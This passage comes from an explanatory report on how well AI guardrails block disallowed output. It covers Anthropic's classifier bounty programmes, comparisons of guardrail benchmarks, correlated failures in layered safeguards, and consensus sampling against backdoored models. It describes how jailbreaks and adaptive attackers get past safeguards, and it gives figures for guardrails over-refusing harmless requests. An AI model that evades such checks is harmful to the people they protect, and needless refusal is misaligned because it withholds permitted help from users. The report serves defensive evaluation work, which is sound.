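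The drawback is that the method rejects some answers. Emde and colleagues tested it on medical questions, with Llama 3 8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million parameters. They took off-topic examples from a general question-answering dataset.

| Largest bound on any off-topic test answer | Benchmark questions answered correctly and accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 66.7% |
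| 1 in 10 billion | 47.7% |

With the one-in-100,000 bound, the system rejected 15% of on-topic answers. When Emde and colleagues chose $k$ only to classify answers well, the bounds were weaker, but the system rejected 99% of off-topic answers and 1% of on-topic ones.

The guarantee limits each off-topic answer separately, not off-topic answers as a group. Emde and colleagues consider a service that handles ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year. With a limit of one in a billion, a particular off-topic answer would appear at most about 0.3 times a year. A thousand such answers could together appear 315 times a year, and there are far more than a thousand ways to answer off topic. Adding up the limits for all of them is impractical and would usually give a useless bound.

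The guide also captures little about meaning. It might accept dangerous medical advice that resembles good advice, since both are on topic. Because the prompt isn't part of its input, it can also accept an answer that fits the domain but not the question. Emde and colleagues' example is a tax chatbot that replies "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. They conclude that the method can keep a model on topic but probably cannot align it.

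### Whose judgment, and which prompts?

| Method | Promise | Judge of harm | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | Average miss rate below a target | Whoever labels the examples | Similar to the calibration examples |
| Jawad and colleagues | Miss rate below a limit, with 90% confidence | Dataset labels | Similar to the calibration examples |
| Kang and colleagues | Average estimated risk below a limit | A guardrail model | Similar to the calibration examples |
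| Einbinder and colleagues, calibrated | Few needless interventions | A language model's labels | Similar to the calibration examples |
| Ji and colleagues, ideal version | Harm budget never exceeded | A cost model | Any prompt with a solution within the budget |
| Ray, calibrated gate | Few tasks with a violation | Labels for violations | Similar to the calibration examples |
| Emde and colleagues | Each off-topic answer unlikely | A small in-domain model | Every prompt |

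Every certificate is affected by errors in the labels used for calibration. Suppose the people who label the calibration examples fail to recognise 10% of violations, and the guardrail misses all of those too. If the certified miss rate is 5% on the violations they do recognise, the true miss rate would be 14.5%. More calibration data labelled the same way would not reveal the problem.

The certificates that rely on calibration also assume that future prompts come from the same source as past ones. An adaptive user breaks this assumption by studying which prompts get through. Ray found that, at a fixed threshold, one short addition to the text being judged raised the miss rate of eight of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

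Ray shows that calibration can allow for such changes if someone has proved an upper limit on how much they can raise the miss rate. The developer then subtracts that limit from the target miss rate for each call. Testing attacks cannot supply the proof, because it shows only that the limit must be at least a certain size. If the limit exceeds the target, this method has no useful setting.

Domain certification, consensus sampling (which compares several models) and exact guardrails for decidable rules all avoid the assumption about prompts. The ideal systems of Ji and colleagues and of Einbinder and colleagues would avoid it too, but their working versions depend on estimates learned from past prompts, and these estimates can be wrong for an unfamiliar prompt.

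## How much do deployed guardrails let through?

In Anthropic's own tests, the first practical version of its Constitutional Classifiers let 4.4% of prepared attacks succeed, refused slightly more ordinary requests and increased computation by 23.7%. The 2026 version adds far less computation, and paid testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. Guardrails that anyone can download did much worse in an academic comparison, where even the best stopped fewer than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. These figures come from attacks that testers chose, so they don't measure how often guardrails miss disallowed output in ordinary traffic.

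### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma and colleagues start from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for which kinds of content are permitted and which are forbidden. Under their rules on chemical weapons, a model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone purify restricted chemicals. A model trained to be helpful, with no training to refuse, writes requests in every category and then harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known styles of attack, and a model also generates new attacks. They also train the classifiers on harmless text from contractors, to teach them what not to block. If the rules change, developers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

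Each training text has one label for the whole text, but the output classifier has to judge unfinished text. Training therefore compares the classifier's estimate after every token with that label. At first, each estimate counts separately. Training then gradually replaces each estimate with the highest one so far, because the system can't take back a decision to stop a reply. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the third eventually counts as 0.7. A false alarm in a harmless text therefore affects every later token, so the classifier learns to give a high estimate only when the evidence is strong.

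### Paying people to break the prototype

Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for security flaws. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 took an active part. Anthropic gave the testers ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate of the time the testers spent is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

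A grading model compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports gave at least half as much detail as the unguarded model on all ten questions, though nine did so on more than six. No report gave similar detail on more than five. Sharma and colleagues believe many high-scoring answers exploited the grading and were less useful than their scores suggest.

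The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so nobody could have deployed it as it was. The programme also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. One report seemed to contain answers to every question, but only because the surrounding software sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

The product contains two classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues measured what each contributed on a sample of prompts from the programme. The safety-trained model alone gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. With the prompt classifier the figure was 2%, and with both classifiers it was 0.5%. The 14% figure is low because testers had often changed their questions to get past the classifiers, and even an unguarded model often gave harmless answers to the changed questions.

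### A version that could be deployed

The practical version covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues gave it a larger set of rules about harmless content, smaller classifiers and new thresholds, then tested it on automatically generated attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. If the classifiers account for the whole difference, they missed about one in 20 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The developers had set the thresholds using their own collection of attacks, so the result may somewhat overstate how well the classifiers work.

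Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. In its announcement of the work (2025), Anthropic describes this rise as not statistically significant, so the sample was too small to measure it well. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so an average over all users understates the effect on a chemistry student.

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four participants got past all eight, all in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

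The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants got feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker could learn this only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated repeat offenders and updated the system.

### What changed in the 2026 version

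Further testing found attacks that exploited the use of separate classifiers for the prompt and the output. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both with a single exchange classifier, then looked for ways to reduce the compute it needed. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

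| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

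The number of vulnerabilities per query measures how hard it was to find a strong attack. It is not a miss rate, because one vulnerability can be exploited many times and the count excludes weaker attacks that succeeded.

The counts are also too small to rank the systems reliably. If the final system were as vulnerable per query as the two-classifier sequence in the row above it, there would still be about a 48% chance of testers finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. That chance would be about 12% if the final system were as vulnerable as the oldest one. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties partway through.

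The evidence that the new system needs less computing is much stronger. The final system uses 3.5% of the computing that the old classifiers used. This adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's summary of the new system (2026). The reduction comes mainly from the probe. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

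About 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage, where the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (0.55) and the classifier's (0.45). In tests on about 7,000 saved exchanges, averaging the scores of a probe and a classifier worked better than either alone. The probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than those of two classifiers, so each caught some attacks that the other missed.

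Anthropic describes the fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, as an 87% drop. The new design probably accounts for only part of that drop. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, their later implementation of the old design refused 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

Some attacks that got past the old classifiers also made the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets through may therefore get worse help than an unguarded model would give, but the loss differed between the two attacks, so other attacks might reduce accuracy less.

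### Bounty hunters and other experts

Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic, which built the system, chose the questions and ran the grading. Paying outside testers makes the attempts more realistic, but Anthropic still decides what counts as a success.

In the bounty programme, nobody found an attack on the sequence of two exchange classifiers that got every question answered in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of a universal jailbreak against the final version is therefore good evidence of what the people who tried could do, but much weaker evidence of what experts with more time could do.

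Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing versions of the system, but don't report separate results for those tests. Readers therefore cannot compare the developer's vulnerability counts with those of a government tester.

### How downloadable guardrails compare

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 guardrail configurations with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They had not sold any of these guardrails or built any for a deployed service. They used nine kinds of attack, GPT-4o judged the answers, and only the most harmful and detailed answers counted as successes. Without a guardrail, 23.7% of attacks succeeded, averaged over the nine kinds.

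The table covers seven of the 13 configurations. The perplexity filter blocks prompts with improbable sequences of words, and Prompt Guard is a very small classifier from Meta. The others use language models as judges, and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it decides. The last two columns are scaled so that 0 is the lowest value among all 13 configurations and 100 is the highest. For false blocks, 100 means the guardrail blocked 22.1% of harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful.

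| Guardrail and what it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Share of the unguarded rate | False blocks (relative) | Added delay (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, prompts | 23.9% | 101% | 0 | 3 |
| Prompt Guard, prompts | 16.3% | 69% | 11 | 1 |
| SelfDefend (direct), prompts | 16.0% | 68% | 100 | 2 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.3% | 60% | 54 | 12 |
| WildGuard, outputs | 15.8% | 67% | 9 | 26 |
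| GuardReasoner, prompts | 13.5% | 57% | 44 | 82 |
| GuardReasoner, outputs | 14.1% | 59% | 9 | 100 |

No configuration was best on every measure. For both WildGuard and GuardReasoner, checking outputs instead of prompts sharply reduced false blocks and let only slightly more attacks succeed, but it added delay because the guardrail has to wait for the reply. The perplexity filter blocked the fewest harmless prompts because it blocked almost nothing, and it let through 95.8% of attacks.

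A prompt guardrail can pass many more attacks than succeed. GuardReasoner passed 28.0% of attack prompts, but only 13.5% produced the most harmful kind of answer, because the model refused or answered poorly in the other cases. On attacks written in Bengali, Prompt Guard passed every prompt, but the success rate was only 4.4%, the same as with no guardrail. A low success rate in a guarded system may therefore have nothing to do with the guardrail.

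One attack, which adapts over several turns of conversation, strongly affects the averages. It succeeded 91% of the time against the unguarded model and 92% when GuardReasoner checked the prompts. Without it, the average success rate of the other eight attacks would be 15.2% for the unguarded model and 3.7% with GuardReasoner, so the guardrail would appear to cut successful attacks by three-quarters instead of by less than half. Any single miss rate for a guardrail therefore depends heavily on the mix of attacks used to measure it.

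### Commercial filters and the trade-off

Kumar and colleagues compared commercial filters, open classifiers and general-purpose language models acting as judges. They report F1 scores, which combine misses and false blocks into one number. But on a set in which every prompt is harmful, a guardrail that catches a share $c$ of them has an F1 score of $2c/(1+c)$, so the score determines the miss rate. The false-block rate can be worked out in the same way on a set in which every prompt is harmless.

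The table does this for SAGE, a set of harmful requests, and PHTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. We assume that every SAGE request is harmful and every PHTest request is harmless.

| Guardrail | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 99.5% | 0% | 0.07 seconds |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 28% | 19% | 0.3 seconds |
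| Llama Guard | 19% | 6% | 1 to 1.5 seconds |
| Enkrypt AI | 18% | 15% | 0.05 seconds |
| Amazon Bedrock | 14% | 12% | 0.2 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 3% | 25% | 8 to 9 seconds |

Azure's filter blocked none of the harmless prompts but missed nearly all the harmful ones, while Claude missed few but blocked a quarter of the harmless prompts and took far longer. Among the systems between these extremes, missing fewer harmful prompts did not always mean blocking more harmless ones. Llama Guard made fewer errors of both kinds than OpenAI's filter, though it was several times slower, and Bedrock made fewer of both than Enkrypt AI.

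The guardrails would rank differently on other test sets. On a set of advanced jailbreaks, Llama Guard missed 55% and Enkrypt AI missed 3%, by the same calculation. Bedrock missed about 1% of those, but it blocked 94% of a popular public collection of harmless ChatGPT prompts. Enkrypt AI employs Kumar and colleagues, so its good results in particular need independent confirmation. All the systems tested were versions from 2025 or earlier.

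*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares six guardrails under five attacks and finds the same three-way tension between security, usability and cost in agents that control robots. Guardrails that act earlier stop an attack sooner. Simply combining text with images can weaken the signal of danger.

### Guardrails disagree about what to block

Every miss rate above depends on somebody's decision about which texts are harmful, and guardrails themselves differ widely on this. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, gave web sentences to three guardrail models of similar size: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came out of academic research. On 257,210 sentences that none of four pretraining filters had flagged, the guardrails gave between 3,921 and 10,800 unsafe verdicts each, or 1.5% to 4.2%.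 (Pretraining filters remove unwanted text before a model learns from it.)

If the strictest of the three guardrails were right about every sentence, the most lenient would have a miss rate of at least 64%. If the most lenient were right about every sentence, the strictest would have a false-block rate of at least 2.7%, more than 50 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 system refused.

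The guardrails also flagged different kinds of content. More than two-thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts were about intellectual property or privacy. Three-quarters of MD-Judge's were about toxic language or the portrayal of groups. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent illegal acts, politically sensitive topics and sexual content. These differences reflect the policies each developer trained its model to apply, so a better classifier would not remove them.

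Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement between guardrails with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Across the full collection, including sentences that the filters had flagged, kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge, and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. A company that used one of these models to test another would mistake many differences in policy for errors.

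Two students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. This figure is not a false-block rate for ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they asked whether to remove a text from training data, not whether a chatbot should say it. The students disagreed on 15% of their verdicts.

False blocks may also affect some groups more than others. Among sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged, Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of those that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The other two guardrails showed gaps in the same direction. Some of the difference could come from the sentences' topics, since a simple list of sexual words also flagged more of the sentences that mentioned transgender people (76.8% against 48.5%). A fairer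 test would change only the identity word in each sentence.

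## Do several layers block more than the best one?

Several layers can block more than the best one, but the gain is usually much smaller than their separate miss rates suggest, because layers tend to miss the same things. They also block more permitted output. In one 2026 study, each of four pairs of safeguards did no better than its stronger member against an adversary who adapted to them. In another, where nobody was trying to evade the system, a set of fixed rules and a language-model judge together missed about an eighth of what the judge missed alone.

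### When miss rates multiply

Suppose that two layers check every output and either can block it. A disallowed output gets through only if both miss it. If their miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share they miss together is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \text{with } \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of layer $i$'s misses, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. If the layers miss independently, $\rho$ is 0 and the miss rates multiply. The table shows what happens when each layer misses 10% of disallowed outputs.

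| Correlation ρ | Missed by both layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

At a correlation of 0.43, the extra layer cuts misses by about half instead of by 90%. In this example, it would help at any correlation below 1. If both layers judge the same text and neither changes it, together they can never miss more than the better one alone.

A correlation between two layers' misses that looks low can still mean one layer adds nothing. If one layer misses 1% of disallowed outputs and the other misses 10%, the highest possible correlation is 0.30, and at that value the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses.

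Layers can have correlated misses even if different people build them in different ways, because some texts are hard for every layer. Suppose that 10% of disallowed texts are hard, and that each of two layers misses 70% of those and 3.3% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if the layers miss independently within each group, both miss 5% of all disallowed texts, five times the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates.

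Safety engineers face the same problem with physical barriers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, warns against judging protection by the number of barriers, because one cause may disable several. Using different kinds of barrier can help make them fail independently but does not guarantee it.

### False blocks add up

A permitted output reaches the user only if every layer passes it. If seven layers each block 5% of permitted outputs independently, together they block 30%. If they all block the same 5%, the total stays at 5%. Overlap between layers therefore lets more permitted output through, but it also reduces how much disallowed output the layers catch together.

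This makes it harder to tell whether another layer is worth adding. A developer could instead make the existing guardrail stricter, which also catches more disallowed output and wrongly blocks more allowed output. A fair test would compare the two options at the same false-block rate, but neither of the 2026 studies described below does so.

Another option is to block an output only when several layers agree. Suppose three independent layers each miss 10% of disallowed outputs and block 5% of permitted ones. If any one can block, the system misses 0.1% and falsely blocks 14.3%. If two must agree, it misses 2.8% and falsely blocks 0.7%, which is better than a single layer on both measures. Correlated errors would shrink these gains too.

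### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, two small open models from 2023. The safeguards were:

- a filter for improbable wording
- a check for unusual tokens
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- two linear probes, one on an early layer of the model and one on a middle layer
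- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a voting method, which runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes the majority result.

An automated search looked for prompts that would get harmful answers on 100 topics. It adapted to whichever safeguard it faced, and Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated every search three times. They separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

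- **Shared weak topics:** whether an adversary who attacks two safeguards separately, with different prompts, succeeds on the same topics.
- **Shared misses on one input:** whether two safeguards both fail on the same prompt. The formula for joint misses uses this correlation.
- **Failure of the assembled stack:** how often an adversary succeeds against all the safeguards running together.

None of these determines the others. For instance, two safeguards might have the same weak topics but no shared misses, because each catches every prompt that an adversary could use to defeat the other.

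Alotaibi and Ahmed measured whether safeguards share weak topics by comparing them with a baseline of repeated searches against Vicuna with no safeguard. Two such runs succeeded on many of the same topics, with an average correlation of 0.62. The correlations for the 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Only five were above the baseline, by at most 0.026, and the three estimates of the baseline differed from each other by more than that, up to 0.094. None of the 15 pairs could therefore be distinguished from repeated runs with no safeguard.

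The safeguards tended to fail on the same topics, so their failures weren't independent. This was mostly because Vicuna gave harmful answers much more readily on some topics than on others. Adjusting for how often it gave harmful answers on each topic without a safeguard removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards. The same adjustment removed only 34% on Llama 2, where the baseline was too unstable for a useful comparison.

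In pairs of layers that included the guard model, the correlation between failures was 0.11 or less. The guard blocked nearly everything the search produced, so there were few failures to correlate.

### Layers that do nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts from the searches against Vicuna. The wording filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them. Their failures had a correlation of 1.00 with each other and with the results of using no safeguard, so high correlations between safeguards here mainly showed that they were blocking nothing. The token check blocked seven prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786.

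Blocking many prompts doesn't guarantee protection either. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but the results were almost the same as with no safeguard because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

The next table shows the results of running the search against whole stacks around Vicuna. The prediction column counts the topics on which separate attacks had defeated every member of the stack.

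| Stack | Attacks that succeeded | Predicted from separate attacks | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Wording filter and token check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal instruction | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token check and voting method | 66% | 59% | 65% |

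None of the four pairs blocked more attacks than its stronger member alone. The six-member stack blocked about seven percentage points more than its best member. With all seven safeguards, seven of 300 attacks succeeded, compared with nine against the guard model alone, which is too small a difference to show that the full set is better. On Llama 2, 6.3% of attacks succeeded against the six-member stack, slightly more than the 5.3% against its best member.

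Every stack except the full one let significantly more attacks succeed than the separate results predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the safeguards, but the randomness of the search could explain much of it. The prediction counts an attack as successful only if several separate searches succeed, which makes a stack look stronger even if its layers have no effect. With no safeguard, one run succeeded on about 74% of topics, so at a correlation of 0.62, two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. That is the success rate predicted for the two probes together, although neither probe blocked any of the attacks aimed at it.

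### The best layer depends on the adversary

When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the single-safeguard tests with a language model as the attacker, a different safeguard worked best. The attacker model tried a median of 24 prompts per topic, compared with 720 for the automated search.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Success of the automated search | Success of the attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
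| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal instruction | 75% | 7% |
| Voting method | 65% | 19% |

The guard model stopped almost all of the automated search's attacks but made little difference against the attacker model. The refusal instruction was the best safeguard against the attacker model but did nothing against the search. A developer who tested against only one of these adversaries would have kept a layer that did little or nothing against the other.

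A developer rarely knows which adversary will turn up, so a layer that adds nothing against one may be essential against another. This is a better argument for layers than multiplying miss rates. But the results for whole stacks come only from the automated search, so they don't show how well a combination would have worked against both adversaries. Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite other work in which attackers defeated a whole safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages one after another.

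Combining the safeguards made Vicuna refuse most harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested it on 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful topics. It refused 8% of them with no safeguard and between 8% and 39% with a single safeguard. In total, 60% of the requests were refused by at least one of the seven single-safeguard systems. The full stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that none of those systems had refused.

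Those extra refusals arose because some safeguards change how the model answers. The refusal instruction changes the model's context and the voting method changes the prompt, so together they can cause a refusal that neither would cause alone. On a larger set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398. Both sets are harder than ordinary traffic, where refusals would probably be less common.

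An automatic grader labelled answers as harmful or harmless, and its label for the same answer sometimes changed. When a person's labels replaced the grader's where available, no pair of safeguards was above the baseline, and the guard model's pairs had already been far below it. The models are old and small, and Alotaibi and Ahmed make no claim about large commercial systems.

### Rules and judges for agent actions

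Layers that work in very different ways can have much less correlated misses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested runtime gates, which check an AI agent's proposed actions. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One layer compared the text of each action with 174 fixed patterns, and four general-purpose language models acted as judges.

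Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their misses were independent, the pair would have missed 1.1%, but it missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.43. The rule layer missed 13.4% on its own and 1.3% when paired with one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent layers: how many independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, would miss as much as the real stack does. If $P$ is the share that all the layers miss together and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, the number is

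$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}.$$

The two judges together were equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges ($\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105 \approx 1.3$), while the rule layer and the judge together were equivalent to 2.1.

A stack can have a value above 1 even when one layer adds nothing, if the layers' miss rates differ. With miss rates of 1% and 10%, if the better layer catches everything the other catches, the value is $\ln 0.01 / \ln 0.0316$, or 1.33. Yang therefore reports this minimum next to each result. In the next table, sending an action to a person for review counts as a miss.

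| Stack | Equivalent layers | Value with complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, and its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

A layer can look better or worse depending on how a test counts its requests for human review. One judge asked for review on 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. The lower figure applies only if someone is available to review the actions before they take effect.

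A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to what it added to a stack. For every combination of three judges, Yang counted the actions that all three missed and an extra layer caught. The rule layer caught an average of 21.5, while a fourth judge caught 5.5. Adding patterns for cloud computing then cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the stacks caught nothing more, because each extra action was already caught by at least one judge in every stack.

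These results do not establish that rules and judges miss actions independently of each other. The data were too limited for Yang's formal test of independence. For one pair, the data were compatible with the judge's odds of missing an action being anywhere from about a third to ten times as high when the rules missed it as when they caught it. On another team's collection of risky commands, the rule pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

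The rule layer also did badly outside the areas it was designed for. On one of the three collections, mostly about cloud systems and software infrastructure, it missed 53% of the actions it should have blocked. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two are completely independent. Yang's project built the rule layer and the three main collections, and used one of them to tune the rules, so the main results may overstate how well the rules work.

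Most importantly, no adversary adapted to the safeguards in any of these tests. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the stack's judges to block it. Alotaibi and Ahmed's wording filter blocked every prompt from one fixed attack but none from the adaptive search.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines several models instead of several filters. The method favours outputs that many of the models give a similar probability. It doesn't have to classify any output as disallowed, so it could help with harms that nobody can see in the text, such as a hidden message or a security flaw planted in long code.

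Suppose there are $k$ models, of which at least $s$ are safe, though nobody knows which ones. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose one of the $k$ models at random and draw an output $y$ from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to $y$.
3. Accept $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest of these values divided by the average of all $k$.
4. If $y$ is rejected, start again. After $R$ rejections, give no answer.

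For example, with three models and $s = 2$, the algorithm accepts an output 90% of the time if the models' probabilities of producing it are 0.02, 0.025 and 0.03. If the probabilities are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.9, the algorithm accepts the output 0.5% of the time, because only one model is likely to produce it.

The algorithm's disallowed mass on any prompt is at most $R$ times the average disallowed mass of the $s$ safest models. In one round, the chance of drawing an output $y$ is the average of the probabilities that all $k$ models give to $y$. Multiplying by the chance of accepting $y$ gives the average of the $s$ smallest of these probabilities, which is at most the average probability that the $s$ safest models give to $y$. Summing over all disallowed outputs shows that the chance of accepting one in a single round is at most the average disallowed mass of those $s$ models. Over $R$ rounds,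 this chance grows by a factor of at most $R$.

Suppose two of three models each produce disallowed output once in a million draws and the third always does. Sampling from a model chosen at random would produce disallowed output about a third of the time. Consensus sampling with $R = 10$ would produce it at most ten times in a million, however the unsafe model behaves.

The bound is still ten times worse than using one of the two safe models directly, but the algorithm works without anyone knowing which models are safe. If all three models produce disallowed output on a prompt, the algorithm can too. Some jailbreaks work on many models, so Kalai and colleagues consider the algorithm better suited to backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a particular model) than to jailbreaks. The same weakness could arise if all the models were KL-regularised versions of one reference model, because they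 could inherit the same disallowed outputs.

This guarantee, like Vyas and colleagues' copyright guarantee, covers a single reply, not a set of replies taken together. It also requires the exact probability that each model gives to an output, which commercial services may not provide.

### When models agree too rarely

Even if consensus sampling is safe, it is useless if it rarely gives an answer. Kalai and colleagues' limit on how often it gives no answer requires more than half of the models to be safe and to overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of no answer after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$, which is 35% for 10 rounds and 4% for 30. However, using 30 rounds instead of 10 also triples the limit on disallowed output.

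Two models that give the same advice in different words may hardly overlap. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the reply. The method is more practical for yes-or-no decisions and other tightly restricted answers.

An image experiment provided a basic check of consensus sampling. Each of its 30 prompts had two ordinary image sources and one that hid a 20-digit number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It gave no answer on 37% of prompts when limited to one round, but answered every prompt when allowed four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of returning hidden numbers could still be as high as 12%. The hidden-number source was also easy to expose, because it gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image 0.

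*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling too often gives no answer and that unsafe models can exploit it by giving safe replies very low probabilities. This can make the algorithm reject more safe replies, so a larger share of the replies it returns may be unsafe. The bound proved by Kalai and colleagues still holds, whatever the unsafe models do.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposes a variant that always returns a reply. If every round fails, it returns one of the rejected candidates. The guarantee assumes that the chance of this is negligible, but with ten rounds that each succeed 10% of the time, 35% of replies are rejected candidates. The proof gives no useful limit on how many of those are unsafe.

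### Averaging models does not give each one a veto

Adding more reference models to a KL penalty doesn't produce consensus either. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalising a model for diverging from two references makes it an average of them. If one reference doubles a token's probability relative to the original model and the other leaves it unchanged, the averaged model raises that probability by a factor of at least 1.41, given the order of KL divergence used in training. The unchanged reference weakens the increase but doesn't prevent it.

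One alternative is to train a separate model on each of several datasets collected for the same purpose. To generate text, the method gives each next token the lowest probability any of these models assigns it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A new model is trained on the resulting text, so users need only one model. In experiments, this reduced unwanted behaviour that came from individual datasets and kept the ability that all of them taught. The method depends on more datasets teaching the useful behaviour than any one harmful behaviour, so a flaw common to all of them would survive.

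## Should safety rest on layers or on the model itself?

Safety should rest on both, because each approach suits different harms. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works best against harms that need precise technical detail. Strict limits on actions work best for agents that could delete files or move money. For text that can do harm without technical detail or any action by the system, developers still depend on training and guardrails together. In these cases, extra layers help most if they fail under different conditions from the existing ones.

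### The case for layers

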